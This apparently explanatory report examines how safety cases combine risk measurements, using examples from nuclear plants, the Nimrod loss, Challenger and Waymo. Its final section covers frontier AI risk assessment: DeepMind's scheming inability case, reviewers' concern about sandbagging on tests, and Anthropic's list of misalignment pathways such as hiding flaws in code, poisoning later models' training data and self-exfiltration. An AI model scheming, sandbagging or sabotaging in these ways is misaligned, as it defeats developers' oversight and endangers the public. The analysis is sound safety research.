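All of these inputs could be accurate. The fault is in averaging them, which lets the medical margin compensate for the biology failure. Before running any tests, the developer can check for this problem by entering the worst possible result for each measurement in turn and seeing whether the combined figure still passes. Once the results are in, reporting the lowest margin next to the mean is enough to expose the failure.

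A summary sentence can hide a weak result, just as an average can. The UK government's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, repeats a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York about diagrams that contain the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to a log. That claim covers both hazards that engineers have removed completely and hazards for which their reasoning is weak, so a reviewer has to open the log and read the worst entries.

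### One hazard divided into five

Suppose a regulator accepts any hazard whose yearly chance of causing a fatal accident is below 1 in 100,000. For a certain vehicle, the chance of a fatal fire is 4 in 100,000, so the fire hazard is not accepted. An engineer then lists fires in the engine, battery, wiring, fuel line and brakes as five separate hazards, each with a chance of 0.8 in 100,000. All five are accepted, although the total chance of a fatal fire has not changed.

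The engineer may be acting in good faith, since there are good reasons to study battery fires and brake fires separately. The same problem could arise with the cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues, whose lists allowed 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack. If each combination caused $1 million of expected harm a year and the limit for each was $2 million, every combination would pass, but the total expected harm would be $560 million a year.

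Risk can also build up through a series of small changes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists too little attention to the cumulative effect of modifications as a common problem with safety cases. If a reviewer accepts any modification that adds less than 10% to a plant's risk, ten modifications that each add 5% will all pass, and together they will raise the risk by 63%.

The check is to add up the risks and compare the total with a limit for the whole system. Under its procedures, the UK Ministry of Defence applies the criteria to individual risks and to a system's overall risk. ONR expects the safety case for a whole nuclear site to assess the site's combined risk in the same way. Barker and colleagues quote a defence leaflet that requires an understanding of the "aggregated risk posed by the whole system", partly so that one project doesn't use up the whole risk budget.

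A developer can also prevent the problem during design. Barker and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted risk among a system's functions at that stage, then adding up the estimated risks during verification. Splitting a hazard into smaller ones then no longer helps it pass, because the smaller hazards share the same allowance. If fire's share is 1 in 100,000, for example, the five kinds of fire get an average of 2 in a million each, and a kind with a risk of 8 in a million fails.

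### Cautious and realistic estimates in one total

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. According to the IAEA, many uses of these assessments, such as showing that a plant meets a numerical safety goal, require the assessment to cover every hazard and operating state. Engineers therefore have to add up risks from very different sources, including equipment faults inside the plant (internal events), fires and earthquakes.

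They may not have been equally cautious about each source. If they have good records of pump failures, they can estimate those realistically. If they know less about how a fire would spread, they may assume that any fire destroys everything in the room. The following invented plant has a fire estimate four times too high. The figures are accidents per million years of operation:

| Source | Figure used in the total | Realistic figure |
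|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 10 | 10 |
| Fire | 40 | 10 |
| Earthquake | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 40 |

If the limit is 100, the extra caution does no harm, because the plant passes even with a figure that is too high. But the total can mislead an operator who uses it to choose between improvements. Suppose the operator can afford to halve either the fire risk or the earthquake risk. By the cautious estimate, halving the fire risk would prevent 20 accidents per million years and halving the earthquake risk would prevent 10. Realistically, halving the fire risk would prevent only 5, so an operator who relies on the cautious estimate would choose the less effective measure.

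An overly cautious estimate of one risk can also make a problem with another look smaller. If poor maintenance doubled the risk from internal events, the total in the first column would rise by 14%, but the realistic total would rise by 25%.

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, advise on such uncertainties for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC distinguishes three types:

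- parameter uncertainty, for example about how often a pump fails
- model uncertainty, for example about how a fire spreads
- completeness uncertainty, which concerns anything the assessment leaves out

The distinction matters in the invented plant because a modelling assumption makes the fire figure too high. An analysis that varied only the pump failure rates would not reveal this. The guidance also covers how to interpret uncertainty analysis results when comparing a risk estimate with the acceptance criteria.

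Engineers can expose unequal caution by listing each source's contribution, stating how cautious each estimate is, and calculating the total twice, once with realistic figures throughout and once with cautious ones. If the two totals lead to different decisions, the choice shouldn't be based on a total that mixes realistic and cautious figures. Each figure in the mixed total may be suitable for checking its source against a limit. The fault arises when someone adds the figures together and uses the sum for another purpose.

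ONR has also seen safety cases in which engineers were cautious because of one uncertainty and then used that caution to excuse a different weakness. In the invented plant, the fire figure is 30 higher than it needs to be. An operator who had never studied flooding might argue that this extra 30 covers the flood risk, and later use the same 30 to excuse a poor earthquake study. ONR advises that operators have less scope to reclaim such margins when the uncertainty is greater.

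### Risks that happen together

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks bundled debts into products called collateralised debt obligations, which paid investors out of the borrowers' repayments. To value one, a bank needed to know how likely the borrowers were to default together. Many used the Gaussian copula, which Barker and colleagues give in this form:

chance that A and B both default within a year = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(p_A), Φ⁻¹(p_B), γ)

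Here p_A and p_B are the chances that each borrower defaults. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each chance into a point on a normal curve, and Φ₂ gives the probability that two linked normal quantities both fall below their points. The number γ sets the strength of the link. For two borrowers who each have a 5% chance of defaulting, the formula gives:

| γ | Chance that both default |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% |
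| 0.2 | 0.52% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 1 (fully linked) | 5% |

The answer varies by a factor of 20, although neither borrower's own chance of defaulting has changed.

With more borrowers, the difference can be enormous. Suppose an investor loses money only if at least 20 out of 100 borrowers default in a year. If each borrower independently has a 5% chance of defaulting, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 10 million. Now suppose each borrower's chance of defaulting is 43% in a recession, which happens one year in 20, and 3% in other years. The average is still 5%, but the investor now loses money in about one year in 20.

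According to Barker and colleagues, the formula appealed to decision makers because it seemed simple, and they often saw its results on colour-coded dashboards. A bank that entered a higher γ would have got a more worrying answer, so the formula was not solely to blame for the crisis. Still, one fixed γ poorly describes borrowers who are nearly independent in ordinary years but default together in a recession.

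ONR gives earthquakes and tsunamis as an example of linked hazards that safety cases wrongly treat as separate. Suppose an earthquake cuts off a plant's outside power in one year in 1,000, and a flood disables its backup generators in one year in 1,000. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both happening in the same year would be one in a million. But if one in ten of those earthquakes causes a tsunami that floods the generators, the chance is at least one in 10,000. An earthquake and tsunami caused this combination of failures at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

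Expected deaths can be added across hazards even when the hazards are dependent, provided that each estimate is right. In the example with 100 borrowers, the average number of defaults is five a year in both versions. Dependence does matter when a decision requires knowing how likely several things are to fail at once, such as how likely a second safeguard is to fail when the first has failed.

Barker and colleagues recommend three questions for finding such links:

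- Does one risk make another more likely?
- Does one risk make the consequences of another worse?
- Would several risks at once do more harm than they would separately?

They warn that experts may miss indirect links, such as staff cuts or postponed maintenance that weaken several parts of a ship. Recalculating the result with the strongest plausible link is therefore worthwhile, even if nobody has found such a link. If the decision changes, the assessor needs evidence that the risks are independent. Better estimates of the separate risks would not be enough, so this problem also comes from how the risks are combined.

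### Harms that nobody measured

A harm that nobody has measured counts as zero in a sum and as the mean of the other results in an average. In the example system, the mean fractional margin was 25.2% with the original biology score of 62%, which passed. If the developer never runs the biology test, the mean of the remaining three results is 29.8%, so skipping the test gives a better figure than passing it.

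Adding up the risks of individual hazards also makes a product look safer when the company identifies fewer hazards. If one company finds 30 hazards in its product and a competitor finds only 20 in an identical one, the more thorough company will report the higher total risk.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, one purpose of a safety case is to document that "all identified risks are tolerable" and as low as reasonably practicable. This can be true of a system whose worst hazard nobody has noticed. No formula can correct that gap in the evidence, but aggregation makes it harder to see, because a total doesn't show the blank row that would be obvious in a table.

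An assessor can check for missing risks by listing the harms before choosing the tests, using accident records and the knowledge of people who work with the system. Every harm then needs an entry, even if it is only "not measured", and the assessor should report the total as a minimum. The assessor can also estimate a rough upper value for each unmeasured harm. If the known risks add up to 40, the limit is 80 and an unmeasured risk could plausibly add 50, the total of 40 doesn't show that the system is acceptable.

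Nobody can list every harm in advance, so the NRC's guidance on completeness also includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action. These measures work well for faults that first appear in a mild form, but they offer much less protection against a hazard whose first sign is a catastrophe.

### Figures more precise than their evidence

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers were seriously worried about the O-rings in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated how much was unknown. Such concerns are easy to leave out of a calculation because they have no number attached.

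NASA's former figure of one in 100,000 for a fatal crash implied that a shuttle flying every day would crash about once every 274 years on average. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. Even if one flight in ten had been fatal on average, there would have been an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so those flights alone couldn't rule out a risk 10,000 times higher than NASA's figure. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a fatal crash to support its figure with 95% confidence from flights alone.

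This comparison is a useful check on any very small probability. The assessor compares the number of tests or years of service needed to support it directly with the number there have been. The rest of the support must come from analysis or judgement, and the chance of a mistake in either can account for nearly all of the overall risk.

ONR has seen operators justify doing nothing with impressive-looking risk assessments whose summaries didn't make clear that the underlying data were insufficient or unreliable. It doesn't accept a low calculated probability as enough to show that an operator has practically eliminated nuclear accidents that could cause a large or early release of radioactivity. The operator also has to justify its claims about the equipment and people it relies on to prevent the release.

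Reporting a result to too many significant figures can also make it look more precise than it is. Barker and colleagues give the crewed ship's upper total to four significant figures, as 4.790 × 10⁻³, even though the range between the upper and lower totals is very wide. A summary that included only the upper total would hide that range.

Replacing numbers with words doesn't necessarily help. Bloomfield and Rushby partly blame the failure of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba on American officials interpreting the phrase "fair chance" in different ways when they decided to support it. A range of probabilities, with the reasons for it, would be better than a vague phrase or a single precise number.

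### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss, recounted in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The government published his inquiry report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

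The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up its safety case between 2001 and 2005. The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of them, H73, was a catastrophic fire started by the hot pipe. BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading the reports.

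The ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". The UK Ministry of Defence (2013) explained in guidance issued after the accident that tolerating a risk means being willing to live with it to gain some benefit, while being confident that it is properly controlled. Nobody had good grounds for being confident that H73 was properly controlled.

The safety case also contained false information about the fire risk. According to MASSC, it stated that the area had a fire detection and suppression system, which did not exist. It also stated that the hot pipe was used only while the engines were starting, when it was routinely used throughout the flight.

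Errors like these in the evidence can make the result very wrong even when the multiplication is correct. Suppose engineers estimate the fire risk by multiplying the rate of fuel leaks, the share of the flight during which the pipe is hot, and the chance that the suppression system fails. They assume that the pipe is hot for 5 minutes of an 8-hour flight and that the system stops 90% of fires. If the pipe is actually hot for the whole flight and the system stops no fires, their estimate will be 960 times too low.

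The leak rate was also far too optimistic. The safety case put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling, a joint between two pipes, at once in a million flying hours. The review found that 30 such leaks occurred in 1988. At the stated rate, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours that year, with more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. If the rate was meant for one coupling, the gap is smaller, because each aircraft has many. A maintenance engineer with the leak records could have found the discrepancy in minutes.

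Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most probably overflowed through a valve during air-to-air refuelling, and that the valve had worked as designed. A risk total calculated only from component failure rates would have omitted the risk of this accident, because no component had to fail.

The review's executive summary describes missed and misjudged hazards, and a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. It does not blame the loss on a mistake in adding up the aircraft's risks, and it gives no figure for the overall risk. Barker and colleagues cite the review as recommending that resources go towards reducing overall risk. But even a perfect method of combining the Nimrod's risks could not have given a useful total until somebody corrected the hazard assessments that went into it.

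Some of the review's other criticisms do concern how safety cases combine and present information. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases often gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, which made the important ones hard to find. He recommended replacing safety cases with more focused "Risk Cases", written within the ministry. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to be more involved. Operators at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, had not known the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

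## When should measurements be kept apart?

An assessor who never adds the results together doesn't need an exchange rate between them, and a good result can't mask a bad one. There are four common ways to do this:

- **All thresholds.** The system is acceptable only if every result meets its own limit.
- **Veto.** A failure on certain chosen measurements blocks the release, whatever the other results are. The assessor may combine the rest.
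- **Strict ranking.** The assessor compares options on the most important measurement and looks at the next one only to break a tie.
- **Profile.** The assessor reports each result separately, without a total, and leaves the decision maker to weigh them.

The example system passes under the all-thresholds rule. But if the developer counts the uncertainty against the system, it fails because of its biology result, however well it does on the other tests.

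Suppose the developer applies the veto rule by giving a veto to the biology test and the expert panel, and averaging the fractional margins of the other three results. The example system passes again. A version with a medical error rate of 6% would fail the all-thresholds rule but pass this one, because the three margins would still average 3.1%. A version that scored 77% on the biology test would fail both. A veto therefore suits a measurement only if no other result could make up for failing it. The developer still needs exchange rates for the measurements without a veto.

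Strict ranking works best when people agree on the order. Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving, for example, put human life ahead of animals and property. But exact ties are rare. A version of the example system that scored 61.9% on the biology test would beat one that scored 62%, even if it made twice as many medical errors. The developer could treat scores within 10 points of each other as tied, but then the ranking can go round in a circle:

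| Version | Biology score | Medical errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 3% |
| B | 60% | 2% |
| C | 66% | 1% |

If close biology scores count as ties and the number of errors breaks those ties, the ranking can be circular. B ranks above A because they tie on biology and B makes fewer errors, and C ranks above B for the same reason. But A ranks above C because its biology score is 12 points higher. Fixed bands, such as 50–59% and 60–69%, prevent this circularity but treat 59% and 60% as different.

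A profile identifies a best option only if one option is at least as good as the others on every measurement. Otherwise, two readers can reach different decisions from the same table, though they can see where they disagree.

These rules still require judgement, because somebody has to choose the limits, the vetoes or the order. A developer who relaxes the medical limit from 5% to 6% in order to release a version with a better filter has traded one measurement for the other.

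### False alarms and near misses

A safe system can fail a test by bad luck. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly fails a safe system 5% of the time, the chance that the system fails at least one is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

With five tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Each extra test raises that chance, so a developer who must pass them all has a reason to run fewer.

The developer could loosen the limits so that each of the 20 tests wrongly fails a safe system only 0.26% of the time, which would keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. But looser limits also make dangerous systems more likely to pass. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and a dangerous system's true value is three standard deviations worse than the safe system's, loosening the limit would raise the dangerous system's chance of passing that test from 9% to 42%.

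Repeating a failed test works better. If a system fails only when it misses the original limit twice in a row, a safe system again has about a 5% chance of failing any of the 20 tests, while the dangerous system has only a 17% chance of passing the test it should fail. The developer has to set the number of attempts in advance, since almost any system will eventually pass if it is retested enough times. Repetition also doesn't correct a flaw in the test itself.

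Pass marks also hide how close each result was. A system that scored 70% on the biology test, completed 16 cyber steps, made serious medical errors in 5% of its answers and had a filter that stopped 90% of harmful requests would pass every numerical test. A system with figures of 71%, 2 steps, 0.1% and 99% would fail. Reporting the margins next to the verdicts shows how close the results were. The developer can also use the limits only to reject systems, then compare expected harm among those that remain.

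### Fewer deaths, but more among pedestrians

The choice between one total and several limits has been debated most thoroughly for self-driving cars. A common test is whether a car causes less harm overall than human drivers would, which the industry calls a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that this is necessary but not enough. They want a car to satisfy six criteria at once:

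- less harm than human drivers cause in comparable conditions and vehicles
- as little shifting of risk as possible, and none onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups
- hardly any driving that would count as negligent in a human, and good defensive driving
- conformity with the industry's safety standards
- no unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour
- attention to ethical questions, such as who is accountable for a crash

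An invented city shows how the first two can conflict. The table gives deaths per year with human drivers and with two designs of self-driving car:

| | Human drivers | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 40 | 55 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 73 |

Design A has the fewest deaths in total, but it kills 50% more pedestrians than human drivers do. Pedestrians would bear more risk so that people in cars could be safer. Design B leaves neither group worse off than with human drivers, but it results in three more deaths a year than design A. If design B did not exist, rejecting design A would mean 30 more deaths a year, so the objection to shifting risk is much easier to accept when there is an alternative.

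A good total can also hide a bad computer driver. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars with 10% fewer deaths than the ordinary fleet, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. If people drove the same cars, there would be even fewer deaths. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the braking system makes up for the harm that the computer driver adds. Comparing the self-driving cars with equally well-equipped cars driven by people would reveal that harm.

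Crash counts leave out other safety problems. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites 74 incidents, reported by San Francisco's fire department, in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. No one definitively showed that these incidents had hurt anybody, but delaying a fire engine puts people at risk.

Splitting the net-harm test into several tests answers only some of these objections. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies it separately to three levels of injury:

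k × injury rate with the system < injury rate with human drivers

If k is 2, the system must cause less than half as many injuries at every level. A car that reduced deaths but increased injuries overall would fail. A car could still pass while shifting risk from its occupants to pedestrians, because the formula doesn't separate them. The framework also excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Koopman and Widen want companies to report all crashes as well as those where the car was at fault, since a robotaxi that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind far more often than a human driver without ever being found at fault.

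### The case for net harm

The best reason to make net harm the main test is that every death matters equally. In the invented city, design A saves 40 people in cars and kills 10 more pedestrians than human drivers would. Nobody can identify the 40, but their lives are worth as much as those of the 10. Most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, so they might well choose the design with the lowest total risk.

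Delay also leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen report that in 2017 Kalra and Groves popularised the view that cars only 10% safer than human drivers should already be on the road. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every 8 days when its cars were driving 4 million miles a week. If the estimate is right, keeping those cars off the road for a year while the company met some further criterion would lead to about 46 more such crashes.

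Checking every group separately also brings back false alarms, because with many groups at least one is likely to look worse off by chance.

According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), United Nations and European Union rules both use human driving as the baseline, and it is unclear how a developer should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

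Koopman and Widen's most practical objection was that nobody could measure net harm early enough. American roads had about one death per 74 million miles, and robotaxi companies had each driven only one to three million. That objection is now much weaker for Waymo. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reported these reductions compared with human drivers:

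| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

This is a profile without a total, and it gives no sign that the cars have shifted risk from their passengers to pedestrians. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%, so being hit from behind has not cancelled out the benefit either. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used public crash reports so that other researchers can check it. Deaths alone are still too few for a precise comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about four in that distance.

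Even so, the total did not protect Waymo from being challenged over one kind of behaviour. Its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, at least 19 times, and in December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that Waymo said there had been no collisions and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The American road safety regulator opened a further investigation in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

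Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that in one incident in January, six vehicles passed the same stopped bus, and only one was a Waymo. The Waymo had first stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active, and the assistant wrongly answered no. To test Waymo's claim, an investigator would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus for both Waymos and human drivers.

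But the regulator has good reason to act even if the claim is true. A fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars, and the company can correct it in all of them. Fixing the behaviour around buses also doesn't require giving up the reduction in other crashes. The net-harm test is more convincing for deciding whether the cars should be on the road at all than for excusing a particular fault. Koopman and Widen make a similar point about the law, which does not excuse a homicide because the person responsible has saved 1,000 lives.

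Their list of criteria has weaknesses too. Some criteria, such as attention to ethical questions, have no measurable limit, so two assessors could apply the same list and disagree. Much of their argument also concerns what the public is likely to accept rather than which policy does the least harm.

### How Waymo decides on a release

Past crash rates can't show that a new version of the software is safe, so Waymo also needs evidence before each release. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria that the company uses:

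| Criterion | What the company examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | hazards from faults, gaps in the design and misuse |
| Cybersecurity | weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| Verification and validation | whether the system meets each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | expected crashes per million miles, by severity |
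| Impeded progress | cars that stop, slow down or get stranded |
| Rules of the road | compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | situations that could cause serious injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | software bugs, judged by their worst plausible effect |
| Risk management | risks that remain above "very low" after mitigation |
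| Field safety | new problems that appear on the road |

Waymo combines some results within a criterion. *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a summary for the public, describes a mixture of qualitative and quantitative evidence. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that engineers simulate many conflicts, record collisions and serious injuries, and aggregate the results. They compare the car with a benchmark, such as a model of an attentive and unimpaired human driver. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, so a good result in one scenario can make up for a bad one in the same group, but not for a failing score in another group.

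Across the twelve criteria, Waymo calculates no total. Favarò and colleagues say that a fully quantitative sum of such different risks is not currently achievable. The company reaches its decision in three stages:

1. The expert in charge of each method reports how the release did against targets that the company set in advance.
2. A steering committee of senior leaders considers all the reports and drafts a recommendation.
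3. A safety board decides whether to approve the release.

The board also decides how to release the software. It can restrict the cars to certain weather or roads, introduce the software gradually, and cap the miles driven in each city. For example, if a new version could plausibly cause up to two serious crashes per million miles, limiting the first phase to 100,000 miles would keep the expected number at or below 0.2.

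Favarò and colleagues call Waymo's approach a "qualitative aggregation of residual risk", in which no criterion dominates the others or automatically blocks a release. A single event can still block one, and has in the past. This flexibility helps avoid blocking safe releases. If each of twelve independent criteria wrongly failed a safe release 5% of the time, a rule requiring a release to pass all twelve would block 46% of safe releases. But board members may be letting a strong result on one criterion offset a weak result on another without stating how much of one makes up for the other. Waymo's paper doesn't include its targets, so outsiders can't tell from it how a weak result on traffic rules, for example, affected a decision.

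Favarò and colleagues describe the debate between overall harm and behaviour in single events as a "false choice", citing Koopman and Widen's paper. The two groups agree that a company needs both kinds of evidence, but they disagree about whether a car that fails one criterion can be acceptable because of its other results.

### Indicators tied to claims

A safety case can also keep measurements apart by linking each one to a particular claim. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose a framework for doing this while a system is in use. Each of their safety indicators has a metric, a threshold, and a period or number of events over which to measure the metric, and is linked to the claims, safeguards or hazardous events it concerns. If a reading misses its threshold, the software marks the indicator red, and the engineers have to re-examine whatever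 it is linked to.

In the example system, the developer would link the filter's result to the claim that the filter stops at least 90% of harmful requests. If the result fell from 94% to 88%, the mean fractional margin would fall only from 25.2% to 23.6%, but with a linked indicator the developer would see that the claim was false and that every claim relying on it needed a new argument or a better filter.

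Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to find the centre line from camera images. One safeguard switches the network off when it can't detect the markings properly. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. The indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.

Suppose the operator then lets the aircraft drift further before the safeguard acts, so that planes spend less time on the runway, and 4 of the next 10 operations are failures. The indicator turns red. Denney and Pai insist that the operator must keep counting failures by the original requirement, since a looser definition would hide the change. Combining the old and new results gives 30 successes in 42, so the estimated reliability falls to 71.4%. They also update their estimate of how often the markings are obscured, and calculate the probability that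 the aircraft runs off the side of the runway:

| | Probability per operation | Risk category |
|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 0.0000160 | low |
| After the change | 0.0000239 | low |

The risk has risen by 49%, but its category has not changed. To catch such changes, Denney and Pai track the ratio of current risk to approved risk, here 1.49. They worry about practical drift, in which operators relax one safeguard after another because nothing has gone wrong yet. In their example, the operator then also delays emergency braking, and the probability rises to about 0.00024, or 15 times the baseline. This violates the safety target, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

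The figure of 1.49 is probably too low for the events they describe. They assume that the markings were obscured on only 4 of the 10 operations, but count the other 6 as successes for the safeguard. If the aircraft needed the safeguard only 4 times, the safeguard failed all 4 times, and its estimated reliability should fall to 67%.

The indicator is also prone to false alarms. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time, as it did in the flight tests, would have about a 47% chance of failing at least 3 times in 10 operations. If the operator grounded the aircraft every time an indicator turned red, many of the groundings would be unnecessary. Asking the engineers to re-examine one claim is much less disruptive, and they can start by collecting more than ten results.

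## What do AI developers and regulators do now?

Waymo has to judge one product that does one job. The developers of frontier AI have to judge models that people use for almost anything, and they usually give their verdict in words. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI reach it in different ways:

| Developer | What it combines | Stated rule | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, scheming case (2025) | tests of two abilities | the model is safe if it lacks either one | whether severe harm really requires both |
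| Anthropic, risk report (August 2026) | ratings of likelihood, harm and safeguards | multiply the parts, then add the products | how large a "low" risk is |
| OpenAI, training guidelines (September 2026) | safety documents for a training run | any one of several senior managers can stop the run | how each manager gets from the documents to a yes or no |

### DeepMind's either-or argument

DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is an inability argument with two steps. The first is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness means knowing what it is and what circumstances it is running in. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, which DeepMind supports with tests on stand-in tasks.

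This rule doesn't require putting the two sets of tests on a common scale, but it works in the opposite way to a veto, because one reassuring result is enough however alarming the other is. If a later model did well on every stealth test, DeepMind could still call it safe as long as it did badly on the situational awareness tests.

An either-or claim also starts with an advantage, because only one of its parts needs to be true. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about the model and gives each of the two abilities a 50% chance of being absent. If the abilities are independent, the assessor is 75% confident that at least one is absent before any test is run. If weak evidence then raises each 50% to 67%, that confidence rises to 89%. But the abilities may not be independent, and if the model has either both or neither, the confidence is only 67%. And if the assessor is 80% sure that severe harm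 requires both abilities, the 89% supports only about 71% confidence in the whole argument.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people from outside the company, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They doubted the case's first step, because ordinary oversight sometimes fails to stop major damage that nobody tried to hide. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

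DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold. Both cases were accidents, but they still count against DeepMind's argument, which relies on the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. A model with the right access might cause severe harm through one bad change that nobody checked.

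The reviewers then weighed the test results. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and gave the answer on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Ability | Claim about the tests | Claim about real use |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | moderate confirmation that the model lacks it | weak confirmation |
| Situational awareness | moderate confirmation that the model lacks it | weak confirmation |

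They decided against publishing numbers because the estimates would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The reviewers thought the exercise was a useful discipline, but they did not find the resulting ratings useful. They also pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging is a shared cause that could make both abilities look absent at once, which would remove the advantage of an either-or rule.

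DeepMind itself listed several defeaters but said the case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk is acceptable. With no defined limit and no estimate of this risk, nobody can calculate a safety margin. The reviewers, who used Assurance 2.0, did not calculate confidence in the top claim because they thought the argument was unsound.

The case also has a gap in its scope, because DeepMind's safety framework assesses misuse, automated AI research and misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developer did not intend) separately. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had considered a person misusing a model that was also scheming. Adding up the three assessments would not reveal a risk that arises only when two of the problems occur together.

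The reviewers made these criticisms on the assumption that the case supported a decision to deploy the model, but they could not establish whether it did or was only research. They also called the case unusually explicit compared with what most developers publish, which is why they could find its weak points. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases more broadly for showing too little of the underlying risk assessment. In other industries, that assessment comes first and sets the acceptable level of risk, and the safety case then shows that the design meets that level.

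### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic gives its overall risk ratings in words. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe, as "very low but not negligible". In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic organised the evidence on sabotage under numbered claims. The first covered what to expect based on earlier models and Anthropic's training methods, and the second covered the results of its alignment tests.

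The next risk report, published in August 2026, went further and set out a formula. Anthropic listed eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as putting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself to computers outside the company. It then divided misalignment into three kinds. The risk from each kind is, in effect, a product:

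risk = likelihood of the misalignment × harm it would do × chance that the safeguards fail to stop it

The total is the sum of the three products, plus the risk from pathways that are not on the list and from people or AI systems that deliberately make a model misaligned. Anthropic argues that both of these extra risks are low. It rates the other parts roughly as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
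|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds already seen | high | low | low |
| Unknown, severe, present everywhere | very low | not rated | somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, only in some situations | low, together with harm | see likelihood | low |

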